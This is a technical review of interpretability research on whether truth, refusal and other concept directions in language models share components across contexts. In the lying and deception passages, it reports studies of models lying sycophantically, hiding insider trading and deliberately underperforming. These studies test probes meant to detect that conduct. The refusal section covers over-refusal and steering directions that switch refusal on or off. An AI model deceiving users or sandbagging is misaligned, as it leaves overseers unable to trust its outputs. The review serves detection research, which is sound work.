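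These results don't show that most concepts are rings or other continuous shapes, because a group of six directions can represent either a curve or a parent with five perpendicular children. The family test also measured each group's contribution as a whole but measured the other SAEs' latents one by one, which makes it easier for a group to cover a family. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the groups from six directions to two, average family absorption rose to 43.4%, nearly the level of the best ordinary SAE.

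### Clusters or a continuum

In the simple family model, the specific parts of a concept's narrow latents are perpendicular to each other. If the concept is instead a manifold (a smooth shape such as a ring or a curved surface), neighbouring latents have similar specific parts, which change gradually along the manifold.

A manifold can still have a shared component. Suppose each month's vector is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a specific part, perpendicular to it, that lies on a ring of radius 2. The cosine between two months is then (1 + 4 cos θ)/5, where θ is the angle between them on the ring. The cosine is 0.89 for neighbouring months, 0.2 for months a quarter of a year apart, and −0.6 for June and December. If the specific parts were perpendicular to each other and had the same lengths, every pair of months would have a cosine of 0.2.

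The difference also affects transfer. A direction extracted by contrasting examples of June with non-month words would rank December below those words. The simple family can't produce such a reversal. Pooling examples from all twelve months would cancel the ring and leave the shared part, as pooling does in a tree.

The two accounts lead to different expectations about an SAE:

| | Tree of separate subtypes | Continuous manifold |
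|---|---|---|
| Cosines between narrow latents | equal among siblings, lower between branches | fall gradually with distance |
| Dimensions that twelve narrow latents span | up to twelve | three for the ring above |
| Effect of a larger dictionary | splitting stops when the subtypes run out | neighbouring latents become ever closer |
| Effect of retraining | the same subtypes return | the boundaries can move |

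In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) varied one quantity at a time, such as the year, the temperature, a person's age or the day of the week, in short texts given to Llama-3.1-8B. They found smooth curves and surfaces in the activations at layer 19. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly too. This suggests that the positions in between are meaningful, which we would not expect if the days were unrelated corners.

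One paper distinguishes three ways for an SAE to represent a manifold. In capture, a few latents span the whole shape and fire together everywhere on it. In shattering, each latent covers a different part of the shape. In dilution, many latents overlap, and no small group covers the shape. The paper's Llama SAEs, which included Matryoshka and four other designs, mostly showed dilution. They needed far more latents to reconstruct a manifold than the manifold had dimensions.

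Individual latents often looked like detectors for part of the range, but not always a continuous part. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that carried information about the decade and others that fired on a particular final digit. Years a decade apart can therefore share a latent that consecutive years do not. This pattern resembles the combination of colour and shape, and fits neither a simple tree nor a gradual decline in similarity with distance.

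Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether decoder directions show which latents belong to the same manifold. They compared nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The three groups were visible in statistics on which latents tend to fire together or tend not to, but not in the cosines between decoder directions. The test is small, but it suggests that low cosines shouldn't be used to assign latents to different concepts. It also counts against a large shared component in these three cases, since that would have given latents of the same concept clearly positive cosines.

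The instability of SAEs across training runs fits the manifold account, because a continuous shape can be divided in many equally good ways. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that even nested training doesn't guarantee the same useful latents from one run to the next. But randomness in training could produce the same instability if the concepts formed a tree, so this evidence is weak unless researchers show that the boundaries between latents move while the underlying shape stays the same.

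Both structures probably occur. Months are ordered and form a ring, whereas the animal categories that Park and colleagues measured follow a branching classification. It isn't obvious which structure better describes truth or refusal. A researcher could test this by ordering the contexts in advance, for example from mildly to severely harmful requests, and checking whether the cosines between their directions fall gradually along that order or drop at category boundaries.

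### From latents back to contrasting examples

A difference of means can be written in terms of latents. If the SAE reconstructs activations well, the direction for a concept is approximately

v ≈ Σ (mean strength of latent i with the concept − mean strength without it) × dᵢ

A latent contributes only if it fires at different strengths on the positive and negative examples. A simple test for a family would be to list the latents behind two directions for the same concept and label the common ones as the shared component and the rest as specific, but either label can be wrong.

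A context can have its own latents without changing the concept's direction. In the example with colours and shapes, the latents for "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine of 0.5. But subtracting red squares from blue squares gives the same result as subtracting red circles from blue circles, because the shape cancels, so the two extracted directions have a cosine of 1 even though they share no latents. Similarly, a latent for "true statement about a city" could combine truth with cities, and comparing true and false statements about cities would remove the city part. Context-specific latents can explain a low cosine between two extracted directions only if some of what is specific to the context differs between the positive and negative examples.

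Two directions can also share a component even when their latents differ. Suppose we extract one "animal" direction from dogs and another from trout, using the same non-animal words as negatives, and the SAE has separate latents for dogs and trout but none for animals. The two directions then share no latents except those contributed by the negatives, yet both contain the component p. A Matryoshka SAE trained on the same activations might give them a common animal latent. The number of shared latents therefore depends on the SAE, but the cosine between the directions does not. Sorting refusal latents into shared and specific ones depends on the SAE in the same way.

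Probes can also find a shared direction that the latents obscure. Chanin and colleagues' probe for words starting with S classified "short" correctly, although the S latent missed it. This one case doesn't show how well a probe trained on only some S-words would transfer to the rest. Testing this would be simple, because the labels are certain and researchers can divide the words into as many contexts as they like.

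Latents are more useful for suggesting what the specific parts of two directions contain. If the difference between two truth directions consists mostly of latents for question marks or the names of cities, the example sets may be unbalanced in those respects. The researcher can balance them, extract the directions again and see whether the cosine rises. The researcher also needs to check the SAE's reconstruction error, since a component the SAE fails to reconstruct won't appear in any list of latents, however much it contributes to the angle between the directions.

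## Truth directions that transfer and truth directions that do not

Researchers disagree about whether truth directions extracted from different kinds of text have anything in common. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) trained probes on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, these probes classified translations of Spanish words as correct or incorrect with over 95% accuracy. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reported that two dimensions are enough to separate true statements from false ones on many topics. But *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) concluded that each task has its own truth direction, nearly perpendicular to most of the others.

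Part of the conflict arises because the studies use "truth" to mean different things. In the two earlier studies, models read finished statements. Azizian and colleagues had the model answer questions and used another model to grade each answer as correct or incorrect. A model often answers wrongly because it lacks the relevant knowledge, so a direction for correct answers may mostly track the model's confidence. Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude correct question answering from their definition of truth.

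### How perpendicular the task directions are

Azizian and colleagues trained probes on Qwen 2.5 7B's last-layer activations at the end of its answers. Their seven datasets covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes trained on general-knowledge questions transferred well to other general-knowledge datasets, but the biology and mathematics probes did not transfer well to other tasks.

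They call two directions "near-orthogonal" if the cosine between them is below 0.5. Such directions can still share a large component, since in the simple family the cosine reaches 0.5 when the shared component is as long as the specific ones.

They also tried to build each task's direction from a weighted sum of the six others. The best sum did worse than the task's own probe. They call this direct evidence that the directions are perpendicular, but a family of directions with a shared component would give the same result, because the other six directions can't reproduce the seventh task's specific component. If the specific components are twice as long as the shared one, the best sum has a cosine of 0.35 with the seventh direction.

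In another test, one probe trained on all seven tasks did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes. Azizian and colleagues argue that overlapping directions would have interfered with one another in the sum. But if directions overlap because they share a component, they reinforce each other when added, so this result doesn't count against a family either.

The paper's strongest evidence is a test on held-out tasks. A probe trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh task itself, and a more flexible probe built from 16 small networks did no better. If the tasks had a large shared component and a strong signal, training on the other six should have come closer to matching the seventh task's own probe.

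### The two-dimensional truth subspace

The directions that Bürger and colleagues found passed a similar test, but across contexts that were much more alike. The researchers used short statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, along with negated versions of the statements. A classifier trained on five topics was about 94% accurate on the sixth.

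Negation was the main obstacle to transfer. Marks and Tegmark had found that, in one layer of LLaMA-2-13B, the truth direction for statements such as "Paris is in France" was roughly perpendicular to the truth direction for negated statements. They suggested that the model also represents how closely two things are associated. A close association, like that between Paris and France, would tend to go with true statements when they are affirmative and with false ones when they are negated, as in "Paris is not in France".

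Bürger and colleagues turned this into a model of the activation:

activation ≈ topic average + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

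The truth direction is therefore t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and t_G − t_P for negated ones. Their dot product is |t_G|² − |t_P|², so they are perpendicular when t_G and t_P have the same length, and their cosine is negative when t_P is longer. The specific components in this family oppose each other, so it can produce the reversals that the simple family can't.

In LLaMA-3-8B, Bürger and colleagues found that t_G separated true from false statements on held-out topics whether or not the statements were negated, while t_P ranked false negated statements above true ones. When they removed both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. The model's representation of truth about cities therefore also had a topic-specific component.

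The relative lengths of t_G and t_P change from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a closely related model, each explained about 33%, and in later layers t_G dominated. By the formula above, the cosine between the affirmative and negated directions should start negative, pass through zero and become positive. Marks and Tegmark had seen this sequence in LLaMA-2-13B. In layers 4 to 10 of the Llama-3.1 model, a probe trained on affirmative statements almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, and in the middle layers it ranked them correctly. Poulis and colleagues therefore see the two-dimensional subspace as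 a stage in the model's processing. Two researchers could study the same model and statements and reach opposite conclusions because they chose different layers.

Whether a truth direction transfers also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, although any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a success.

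It is less clear how far such directions extend beyond plain statements. Bürger and colleagues' classifier was 94% accurate on 104 clear-cut lies and honest replies in role-play scenarios. But *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a probe trained on bare factual statements can struggle in chat settings.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues tested transfer over a wider range. They assembled true and false claims of five types:

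- definitional, such as the number of sides of a triangle
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as a valid or invalid inference
- fictional, such as who carried the ring in Tolkien's story
- ethical, such as whether an action is wrong

The ethical set had 4,000 examples and each of the others about 1,200.

They added two sets about lying. For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model a science or mathematics question to find its preferred answer. They then asked again, adding a message from a supposed expert who favoured a different answer. The model lied if it switched to the expert's answer. In the matching honest example, the expert favoured the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

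For expectation-inverted lying, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and gave it true and false statements to make. They labelled the true statements as lies because the user now expects false ones. They also used three existing tests, in which the model hides insider trading, deliberately underperforms or lies while playing a role.

Ying and colleagues mainly studied Llama-3.3-70B, and Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern. They trained logistic regression probes on activations averaged over the tokens of each response. In the 70B model, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes for the five truth types also worked well on one another's domains. For example, the probe trained on definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth. The transfer was this good partly because they chose the layer and the type of probe for good transfer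 among these five types.

On the two lying sets, the same probes scored only about 0.55. In the reverse tests, the sycophancy probe scored 0.60 on definitional truth, and the expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five types. Ordinary cosine similarity explained about half of the variation in transfer, while a version that gives more weight to dimensions where the data vary more explained nearly all of it.

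The labels for expectation-inverted lying are reversed, so a probe that detects factual truth should rank this set backwards, with an AUROC near 0. A probe that detects whether a statement is what the prompt calls for should score near 1. The probes for the five types did neither, so the dishonest role seems to disrupt truth detection itself.

The probe trained on all the domains together also works on both lying sets, so it must rank true statements above false ones after an ordinary prompt and below them when the model is playing a dishonest person. Its direction can't represent only factual truth, and may partly represent whether a statement is what the prompt calls for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a probe trained only where the model complies with its instructions can't distinguish truth from the prescribed answer. Training on mixed contexts recovered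 the truth with an AUROC of 1.000 in the final layer of the main model tested, though this training also used more examples.

The distance between sycophantic lying and the other kinds of falsehood also depends on the model's training. Probes for four of the truth types (all but ethical) scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, which have not been trained as chat assistants. In the chat versions, the probes scored 0.62 and 0.59. Scores also dropped in two Qwen models, but only when stronger regularization kept the probes' weights smaller. If truth directions form a family, chat training can change the sizes of its shared and specific components.

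### Removing one direction after another

A pooled direction can work in every domain even if the domains share nothing. Ying and colleagues also took the truth signal apart with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes the procedure, which repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear probe, with weight vector w, to predict the concept.
2. Remove the component along w from every activation h, which gives h′ = h − (w · h / |w|²) w.
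3. Train a new probe on the new activations.

Ying and colleagues introduced a stratified version that removes the most widely shared directions first. They trained on all domains together and extracted five directions. The first was between 85% and 100% accurate on every domain, and the later ones also did well across domains. Next, they removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, such as the definitional, empirical and fictional sets. Finally, they extracted four directions from each domain separately. The counts in the paper's text add up to 14 shared directions removed before this last step, but a caption gives 21.

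The last directions score near chance on most other domains partly because the earlier stages removed shared directions until little transfer remained. Their accuracy on their own domains is more informative. Each domain kept a usable truth signal after losing more than a dozen dimensions, which suggests that part of the signal is specific to that domain.

The five general directions are harder to fit into a hierarchy, which needs only one component at the top. They are perpendicular because each new probe can use only what the earlier removals have left, but that does not explain why so many of them are accurate.

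A single component could be enough, because five perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 0.45 with the same shift, and a strong signal is still detectable at that cosine. If the scatter is the same in every direction, rotating all five directions around the shift gives another set that works just as well, so the directions in any one set need not correspond to separate parts of the model's representation.

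INLP can produce such directions whenever its probes don't point exactly along the shift. If a probe has a cosine of 0.6 with the shift, removing its direction leaves 80% of the shift's length for the next probe. This misalignment is likely because a probe's weights also compensate for correlated disturbances and are learned from a limited number of examples.

The model may also encode truth redundantly, in several dimensions that carry much the same information. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found a related pattern for deception, with the signal spread over many directions that were each too weak alone. Combining about five of them gave an AUROC above 0.90, but they did not form a coherent subspace. Neither redundancy nor a single shift split into parts requires a hierarchy.

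### Erasing one domain at a time

Ying and colleagues' second experiment used least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which removes linear information about a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. For a yes-or-no concept, it makes the averages of the two classes equal by editing only one dimension. A linear probe trained on the edited activations can do no better than one that ignores them. One LEACE step can therefore erase a signal in which INLP finds several accurate directions.

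They erased truth for one of the five types, trained new probes on each domain and measured transfer again. Probe performance on the erased domain fell to chance. Probes for the other domains remained perfect on their own domains and still transferred to some domains, but failed completely on others. The failures depended on both the erased domain and the training domain.

The simple family makes a definite prediction here. Suppose all the domains' shifts have the same length, the same cosine c with one another, and scatter that is equal in every direction. Erasing one domain's shift lowers the cosine between any two others to

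c / (1 + c)

A cosine of 0.8 falls to 0.44, and one of 0.2 falls only to 0.17. Every pair loses the same amount, and no pair becomes perpendicular. Ying and colleagues found failures that were selective and sometimes complete, so one component shared by all domains plus one specific to each can't explain them.

One tree can't include both of the groups of truth types that Ying and colleagues describe, although a tree with several levels could explain uneven losses, because erasing a domain would do more damage to its close relatives. They found directions shared by definitional, empirical and fictional truth, and infer a component shared by definitional, logical and ethical truth. Both groups contain definitional truth and neither contains the other, but any two groups in a tree must either be separate or have one inside the other.

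The second group comes from a statistical fit rather than a direct measurement. Ying and colleagues assumed that a probe's AUROC above chance is the sum of contributions from components, each shared by some set of domains, and looked for a small number of components that would reproduce the results before and after erasure. The largest ones belonged to groups of three to six domains. Two features of the method weaken this result. AUROC can't exceed 1, so contributions aren't additive when the signal is strong. The fit also penalizes each component once, however many domains share it, so it favours shared components over those specific to one domain. Still, the selective failures were observed before any fitting and are good evidence that the sharing is uneven.

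### Steering with general and specific directions

If the general direction is the shared component and the model uses it, steering along it should make the model more truthful. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions from a verified version of SimpleQA. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name, and measured

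log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Adding a domain-specific direction raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while adding the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, equivalent to changing the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about +5% and −7%. They were largest where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer (about +0.10 and −0.11) and close to zero where it favoured the wrong one. The interventions therefore affected the model's confidence more than which answer it chose.

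The comparison also favours the specific directions because many came from factual datasets and SimpleQA tests factual knowledge. The general direction came from data that included sycophancy, and the sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm. If the general direction is a superposition of specific ones, as Ying and colleagues suggest, it could be useful for detection even if the model never uses it as a unit.

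The extraction method may matter as much. Marks and Tegmark took directions from affirmative and negated statements about cities and used them to push LLaMA-2-13B towards judging false translations of Spanish words as true. The difference of means moved the model's judgement 85% of the way to its judgement of true statements. The weights of a logistic regression probe moved it only 33% of the way, although the two had similar accuracy as classifiers. INLP directions are also probe weights, so a general direction might steer better if researchers extracted it as a difference of means.

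Even the 85% is not clear evidence of a shared truth component, because a difference of means between likely and unlikely text, unrelated to factual truth, moved the same judgements 70% of the way.

### Where transfer breaks down on harder statements

Ying and colleagues varied the type of truth but mostly used simple claims. Poulis and colleagues kept the subject fixed and made the statements harder to check. Their statements about cities ranged from "The city of Paris is in France" to claims about how many of five or six listed cities are in a given country. Their equations had one, two or three operations. They tested four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and focused on Llama-3.1-8B.

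Truth about single cities was readable from early layers, while truth about arithmetic and longer lists became readable much later. At layer 25, a probe trained on single cities also worked on negated statements and on pairs joined by "and", but mostly failed on longer lists. A probe trained on equations with one operation did much worse on equations with two, and worse still with three.

Some of these failures are weak evidence about whether truth directions are related. On the hardest equations, even a probe trained on that task had an AUROC of only 0.59 with one of the prompts, so there was hardly any linear signal for another probe to find. The lists of five cities are more informative, because a probe trained on them scored 0.82, while a probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on them.

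If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, those values correspond to gaps of about 1.3 and 0.25 standard deviations, so the probe from the shorter lists kept about a fifth of the gap. The near-chance score reflects both a poorly aligned direction and a weak signal, because a fifth of a much larger gap could still have given useful transfer. Poulis and colleagues also note that their harder statements were longer, so length may account for some of the failure.

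Asking the model to judge the statement changed the directions as well. For the simpler statements about cities, the direction from bare statements was almost perpendicular to the direction from the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?". Different wordings of the question gave closely aligned directions. The questions also improved some transfers. For example, a probe trained on equations with two operations transferred only weakly to the simpler city statements without a question, but it reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt asked about correctness.

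## Refusal and other concepts extracted in different contexts

The truth studies mostly tested whether a direction detects a concept in a new context. With refusal, researchers can also test whether directions from different contexts change a model's behaviour in the same way. Chat models refuse requests for many reasons, such as when a request is harmful, requires abilities the model lacks, or omits information needed to answer it. If refusal is a family, directions extracted from these cases should share a component that makes the model refuse regardless of the reason.

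### Eleven sets of requests

Joad and colleagues assembled 11 sets of prompts from four public benchmarks (WildGuardMix, SorryBench, CoCoNot and XSTest). The sets cover four kinds of refusal:

- six sets concern safety and content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice
- two concern capability: tasks the model can't do, and "humanizing" questions that treat it as a person
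- two contain requests that are incomplete or have no determinate answer
- one comes from XSTest, a test of over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests that merely look harmful

For each set, they took 32 of these prompts and 32 benign ones, recorded the activations near the start of the model's reply and computed the difference between the two groups' means. They did this in the chat versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

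The published cosines, which are for Gemma only, range from −0.06 to 0.92. The paper calls 0.4 to 0.6 typical, though only a third of the pairs fall in that range. The cosines average 0.71 among the safety directions (including the one from XSTest) and 0.64 among the four capability and underspecification directions, but only 0.42 between these two categories.

This is roughly what a hierarchy predicts, but the directions don't form an exact tree. CoCoNot's safety direction has a cosine of 0.66 with WildGuardMix's safety direction and 0.72 with the direction for indeterminate requests, but those two directions have a cosine of only 0.31 with each other. In a simple tree, the two lowest cosines, 0.31 and 0.66, would be equal.

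Sampling noise explains little of the spread. New samples of 32 prompts from the same set gave directions with average cosines of about 0.97 to 0.99, but some sets contain only about 50 prompts, so these samples can overlap. Joad and colleagues ran a cleaner check by drawing separate small samples from a pool of almost 20,000 prompts. Their directions had an average cosine of 0.96 with the direction from the whole pool.

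### Steering until the model refuses everything

The steering experiments used directions of equal length, tested on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. A classifier called WildGuard identified refusals. At the main strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the benign ones with every direction. Most directions had similar effects in Llama and Qwen. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests. With that direction, Llama refused about two thirds of the prompts and Qwen about half.

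Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions all act like one control over whether the model refuses and differ mainly in how it refuses. When they steered Gemma with the humanizing direction on 25 harmful prompts, it cited its own limitations, such as having no body, in all of its refusals. With the direction for incomplete requests, it treated the request as unclear in 76% of them, regardless of how clear the request was. In Llama, the style depended less on the direction, and safety refusals were the most common type even with the humanizing direction.

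A family could explain both results if the shared component caused the refusal and the specific component set its style. But the equal refusal rates are weak evidence, because a model that already refuses everything can't refuse more. Weaker pushes are more informative. The table shows the share of benign prompts that Gemma refused under them, as reported in an appendix.

| Directions | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
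|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four for capability and underspecification | 20–24% | 38–40% | 47–71% | 88–97% |
| Seven for safety, including XSTest | 21–29% | 56–82% | 96–100% | 98–100% |

At strength 30, the two groups don't overlap. With 100 benign prompts, the standard error of each rate is about five percentage points, so the gap between 38% and 65% is unlikely to be due to chance. Joad and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that the directions remain distinguishable at moderate strength.

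The gap is roughly what we would expect if the refusal directions form a family. At strength 60, three of the four capability and underspecification directions cause 66 to 71% over-refusal, about as much as the crime and hate speech directions cause at half that strength. Suppose Gemma's refusal depends on the activation's component along the crime direction, and steering works in proportion to how much it changes that component. The four directions have cosines of 0.40 to 0.57 with the crime direction, so they should need 1.7 to 2.5 times its strength to have the same effect.

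This calculation is rough, and the choice of the crime direction is arbitrary. It also fails for the direction extracted from requests for professional advice, which has a cosine of 0.80 with the crime direction but causes more over-refusal at strength 30 (82% against 66%). Directions could also have similar steering effects without sharing a component, since *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports several independent directions that control refusal.

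The results for Llama at low steering strengths are hard to use, because the accuracies in the table don't follow from the refusal rates beside them. The same table gives unsteered refusal rates of 44% for harmful prompts and 26% for benign ones, while the paper elsewhere gives 50% for both.

The classifier may also make the directions look more alike than they are. When human annotators disagreed about a response, WildGuard tended to classify requests for clarification and statements of the model's limits as refusals, so "I don't understand" and "I won't help with a crime" count as the same outcome. The study also doesn't test the directions as detectors, so we don't know whether they detect one another's requests equally well. For example, it doesn't report how well the hate-speech direction separates incomplete requests from ordinary ones.

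### What the directions have in common

All the directions except the one from XSTest used benign prompts from a single pool, taken from WildGuardMix. Joad and colleagues don't discuss how this affects the cosines. If hate speech, incomplete requests and the benign pool had nothing in common and their average activations were equally far apart, the refusal directions for hate speech and incomplete requests would still have a cosine of 0.5, because they would be edges of a regular simplex that share a corner. The ten directions that share benign prompts have an average cosine of 0.59, so the average is hardly evidence of a shared refusal component.

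Individual pairs vary widely around this average, however. Two of SorryBench's four directions have a cosine of about 0.9 with CoCoNot's safety direction, and the other two are above 0.8. These values are much higher than shared negatives alone would produce in a regular simplex. At the other extreme, WildGuardMix's safety direction has a cosine of only 0.13 with the direction for incomplete requests, even though the two share negatives.

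The origin of the prompts probably also affects how similar the directions are. The SorryBench and CoCoNot directions compare WildGuardMix's benign prompts with prompts from another dataset, so they can include differences in wording or format unrelated to refusal. The WildGuardMix and XSTest directions each compare prompts within one dataset. The SorryBench directions have an average cosine of 0.48 with CoCoNot's four capability and underspecification directions, compared with 0.24 for the WildGuardMix direction and 0.12 for the XSTest direction.

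CoCoNot's safety direction has an average cosine of 0.64 with the same four directions, although it is supposed to represent much the same thing as WildGuardMix's direction. Joad and colleagues are right that the clusters don't follow the datasets, since CoCoNot's safety direction falls in the safety cluster. But the sizes of the cosines seem to depend on the dataset as well as on the kind of refusal.

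The best evidence for a shared component is therefore the cosine of 0.63 between the WildGuardMix and XSTest directions, which used different negatives and did not include differences between datasets. In the simple family model, a cosine of this size would make each direction's specific component about three quarters as long as the shared one. Measuring how much safety refusals share with other kinds would require benign prompts that match each set in format and source.

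Even this shared component may represent harmful requests more than refusal. Joad and colleagues also extracted a direction from benign prompts alone, contrasting those that Gemma wrongly refused with those it answered. This direction had a cosine of about 0.1 with the one that contrasts refused harmful prompts with answered benign prompts. Both directions run from the same answered prompts to refused ones, so a large general refusal component should have made them similar. Noise can't explain all of the difference, because separate estimates of the benign-only direction had a cosine of 0.77 with one another. Joad and colleagues conclude that the usual direction reflects the contrast between harmful and benign requests, which fits poorly with their claim that the directions share a substantial refusal component.

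Joad and colleagues also found that directions from single categories worked poorly for removing refusal in other categories, and that a direction from mixed categories did better.

### Shared latents and specific ones

Joad and colleagues attribute the similar steering effects to a core of latents shared by all kinds of refusal, with other latents specific to particular styles or subjects. For each set, they ranked the 16,384 latents of an SAE by how much more often each fired on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones, then compared the top 1,000 across sets.

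At the layer used for steering, any two of these lists shared between 767 and 977 latents. Two random lists would share about 61. The paper also states that 893 latents appear on all 11 lists, which is impossible if two of the lists share only 767.

The number of latents two lists share is also a poor predictor of the cosine between their directions. The lists for incomplete requests and XSTest share 849 latents, but their directions have a cosine of −0.06. The directions for CoCoNot's safety set and SorryBench's hate-speech set have a cosine of 0.88, even though their lists share only 771 latents. The lists rank latents only by how often they fire, whereas a difference of means also depends on how strongly they fire.

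The length of the lists may explain part of the overlap. An SAE activates few of its latents on any one token, so there may not be 1,000 that fire clearly more often before a refusal. If there aren't, latents that show no difference would fill the rest of each list, and many of them could be the same across lists.

The ten highest-ranked latents from each set would be more informative, because adding the average of their decoder directions was enough to steer the models, while random latents had much weaker effects. The paper gives no overlap figures for them, but it lists examples of latents that recur across datasets and others that appear in only one. For instance, latents for drawing pictures and transcribing audio appear only among requests the model can't fulfil.

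Some of the recurring latents are hard to interpret. One is labeled "missing input" in the combined data but "malware and doxxing requests" in the dataset about crimes. The latent may have several meanings, or the labels may differ only because GPT-4 wrote each one from the prompts in that dataset that activated the latent most. The list makes a shared core plausible, but we can't determine its size from the overlap figures.

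### Subject matter or reason for refusing

Directions could also differ because hate-speech prompts are about different subjects from, say, requests for medical advice. To check this, Joad and colleagues had a language model label the subject of every prompt without seeing which set it came from. Every set covered many subjects. Politics and law appeared in all 11 sets, and technology and health in 10 each. The proportions can still differ between sets, and the check doesn't cover wording or format.

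They also tried to change the reason for refusal while keeping the subject the same. They had a language model rewrite the 32 prompts used to extract a direction so that the new prompts would elicit a different kind of refusal. They then extracted a new direction from the rewritten prompts, steered Gemma with it on 50 harmful prompts, and counted the refusals that gave the new reason.

Turning safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities raised the number of refusals citing those limits from 6 to 26. The other five rewritings had weaker results. Three that moved prompts towards safety raised safety refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, which could easily be chance, and two had no effect in the intended direction.

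Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing. The one large change supports this, but the rewriting model had seen example prompts from the target category and may have copied their format along with the reason. The counts before steering also come from the unsteered model, and the same model steered with the original direction would be a better comparison. The experiment measures the wording of refusals, so researchers would still need the cosines between the original and rebuilt directions to determine how much of the angle between the original directions comes from the reason for refusing.

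### Two contexts that pose different questions

The refusal directions at least concern one broad behaviour, but the contexts in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry* (LeVi, David and Fomin, 2026) differ so much that they may not involve a single concept.

LeVi and colleagues used the names of 80 objects, of which 20 belong in the desert, 20 in the ocean and 40 in neither. They put each name after one of three introductions. In two of these, they asked whether the object is found in the desert or in the ocean. In the third, they described a man called Bob who travelled to Egypt and rode a desert animal, and asked whether the animal could be the named object. For each introduction, they used the model's yes-or-no answers as labels and extracted a direction from the final layer by contrasting "yes" objects with "no" objects.

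| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, Bob and desert | −0.04 | 0.47 |
| Cosine, Bob and ocean | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Cosine, desert and ocean | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| AUROC, Bob direction | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| AUROC, desert direction | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, ocean direction | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The Bob and desert directions in Llama have a very low cosine and equal accuracy, but their accuracy is measured on different questions. Each AUROC measures how well a direction predicts the answers to its own question for objects left out of the extraction, and those answers differ. For example, a cactus is found in the desert but is not something people ride. Llama said "yes" to 25 objects for the desert and only 8 for Bob. We should expect two different concepts to have different directions, and with only 8 positive examples, sampling noise probably lowers the cosine further.

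The 0.43 between desert and ocean in Llama is more surprising, since few objects belong in both places. The two questions differ by only one word, and both directions run from objects that get a "no" to objects that get a "yes". Just before the model answers, the final layer may mostly represent the coming answer, so the component the directions share could represent the answer "yes".

The steering results are compatible with this. Steering with the desert direction made both models say that at least 11 of 12 unrelated objects, such as a piano, are found in the desert, but it had little effect on their answers to open questions. LeVi and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to the difference in format. A direct test would be to steer with the desert direction while asking about the ocean. If the model again says "yes" to everything, the direction has little to do with deserts.

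The study tests transfer on only one pair of objects, a camel and a lizard, and both the desert direction and the Bob direction rank the camel higher. One pair can't establish whether either direction works in the other's context, so we can't infer from the near-zero cosine how a single concept changes between contexts.

### Two and three in different kinds of picture

The vision experiments by Sonthalia and colleagues hold the concept constant more strictly, because the step from two to three is the same whether a picture shows dots, spheres, raised fingers or a handwritten digit. All 46 models had a direction for this step that was more consistent than a random baseline within each kind of picture, but only 46.9% of the comparisons between different kinds beat the baseline.

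The average hides large differences between models. The table gives approximate cosines between the directions for different kinds of picture, with the same correction for noisy single images. A dash means no detectable similarity above the baseline.

| Pair | Supervised | DINOv3 | MAE | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots and spheres | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Dots and fingers | under 0.1 | 0.2 | – | 0.15 |
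| Fingers and spheres | – | 0.2 | – | 0.35 |
| Digits and fingers | – | – | – | 0.35 |
| Digits and dots | under 0.1 | – | – | 0.25 |
| Digits and spheres | – | – | – | 0.25 |

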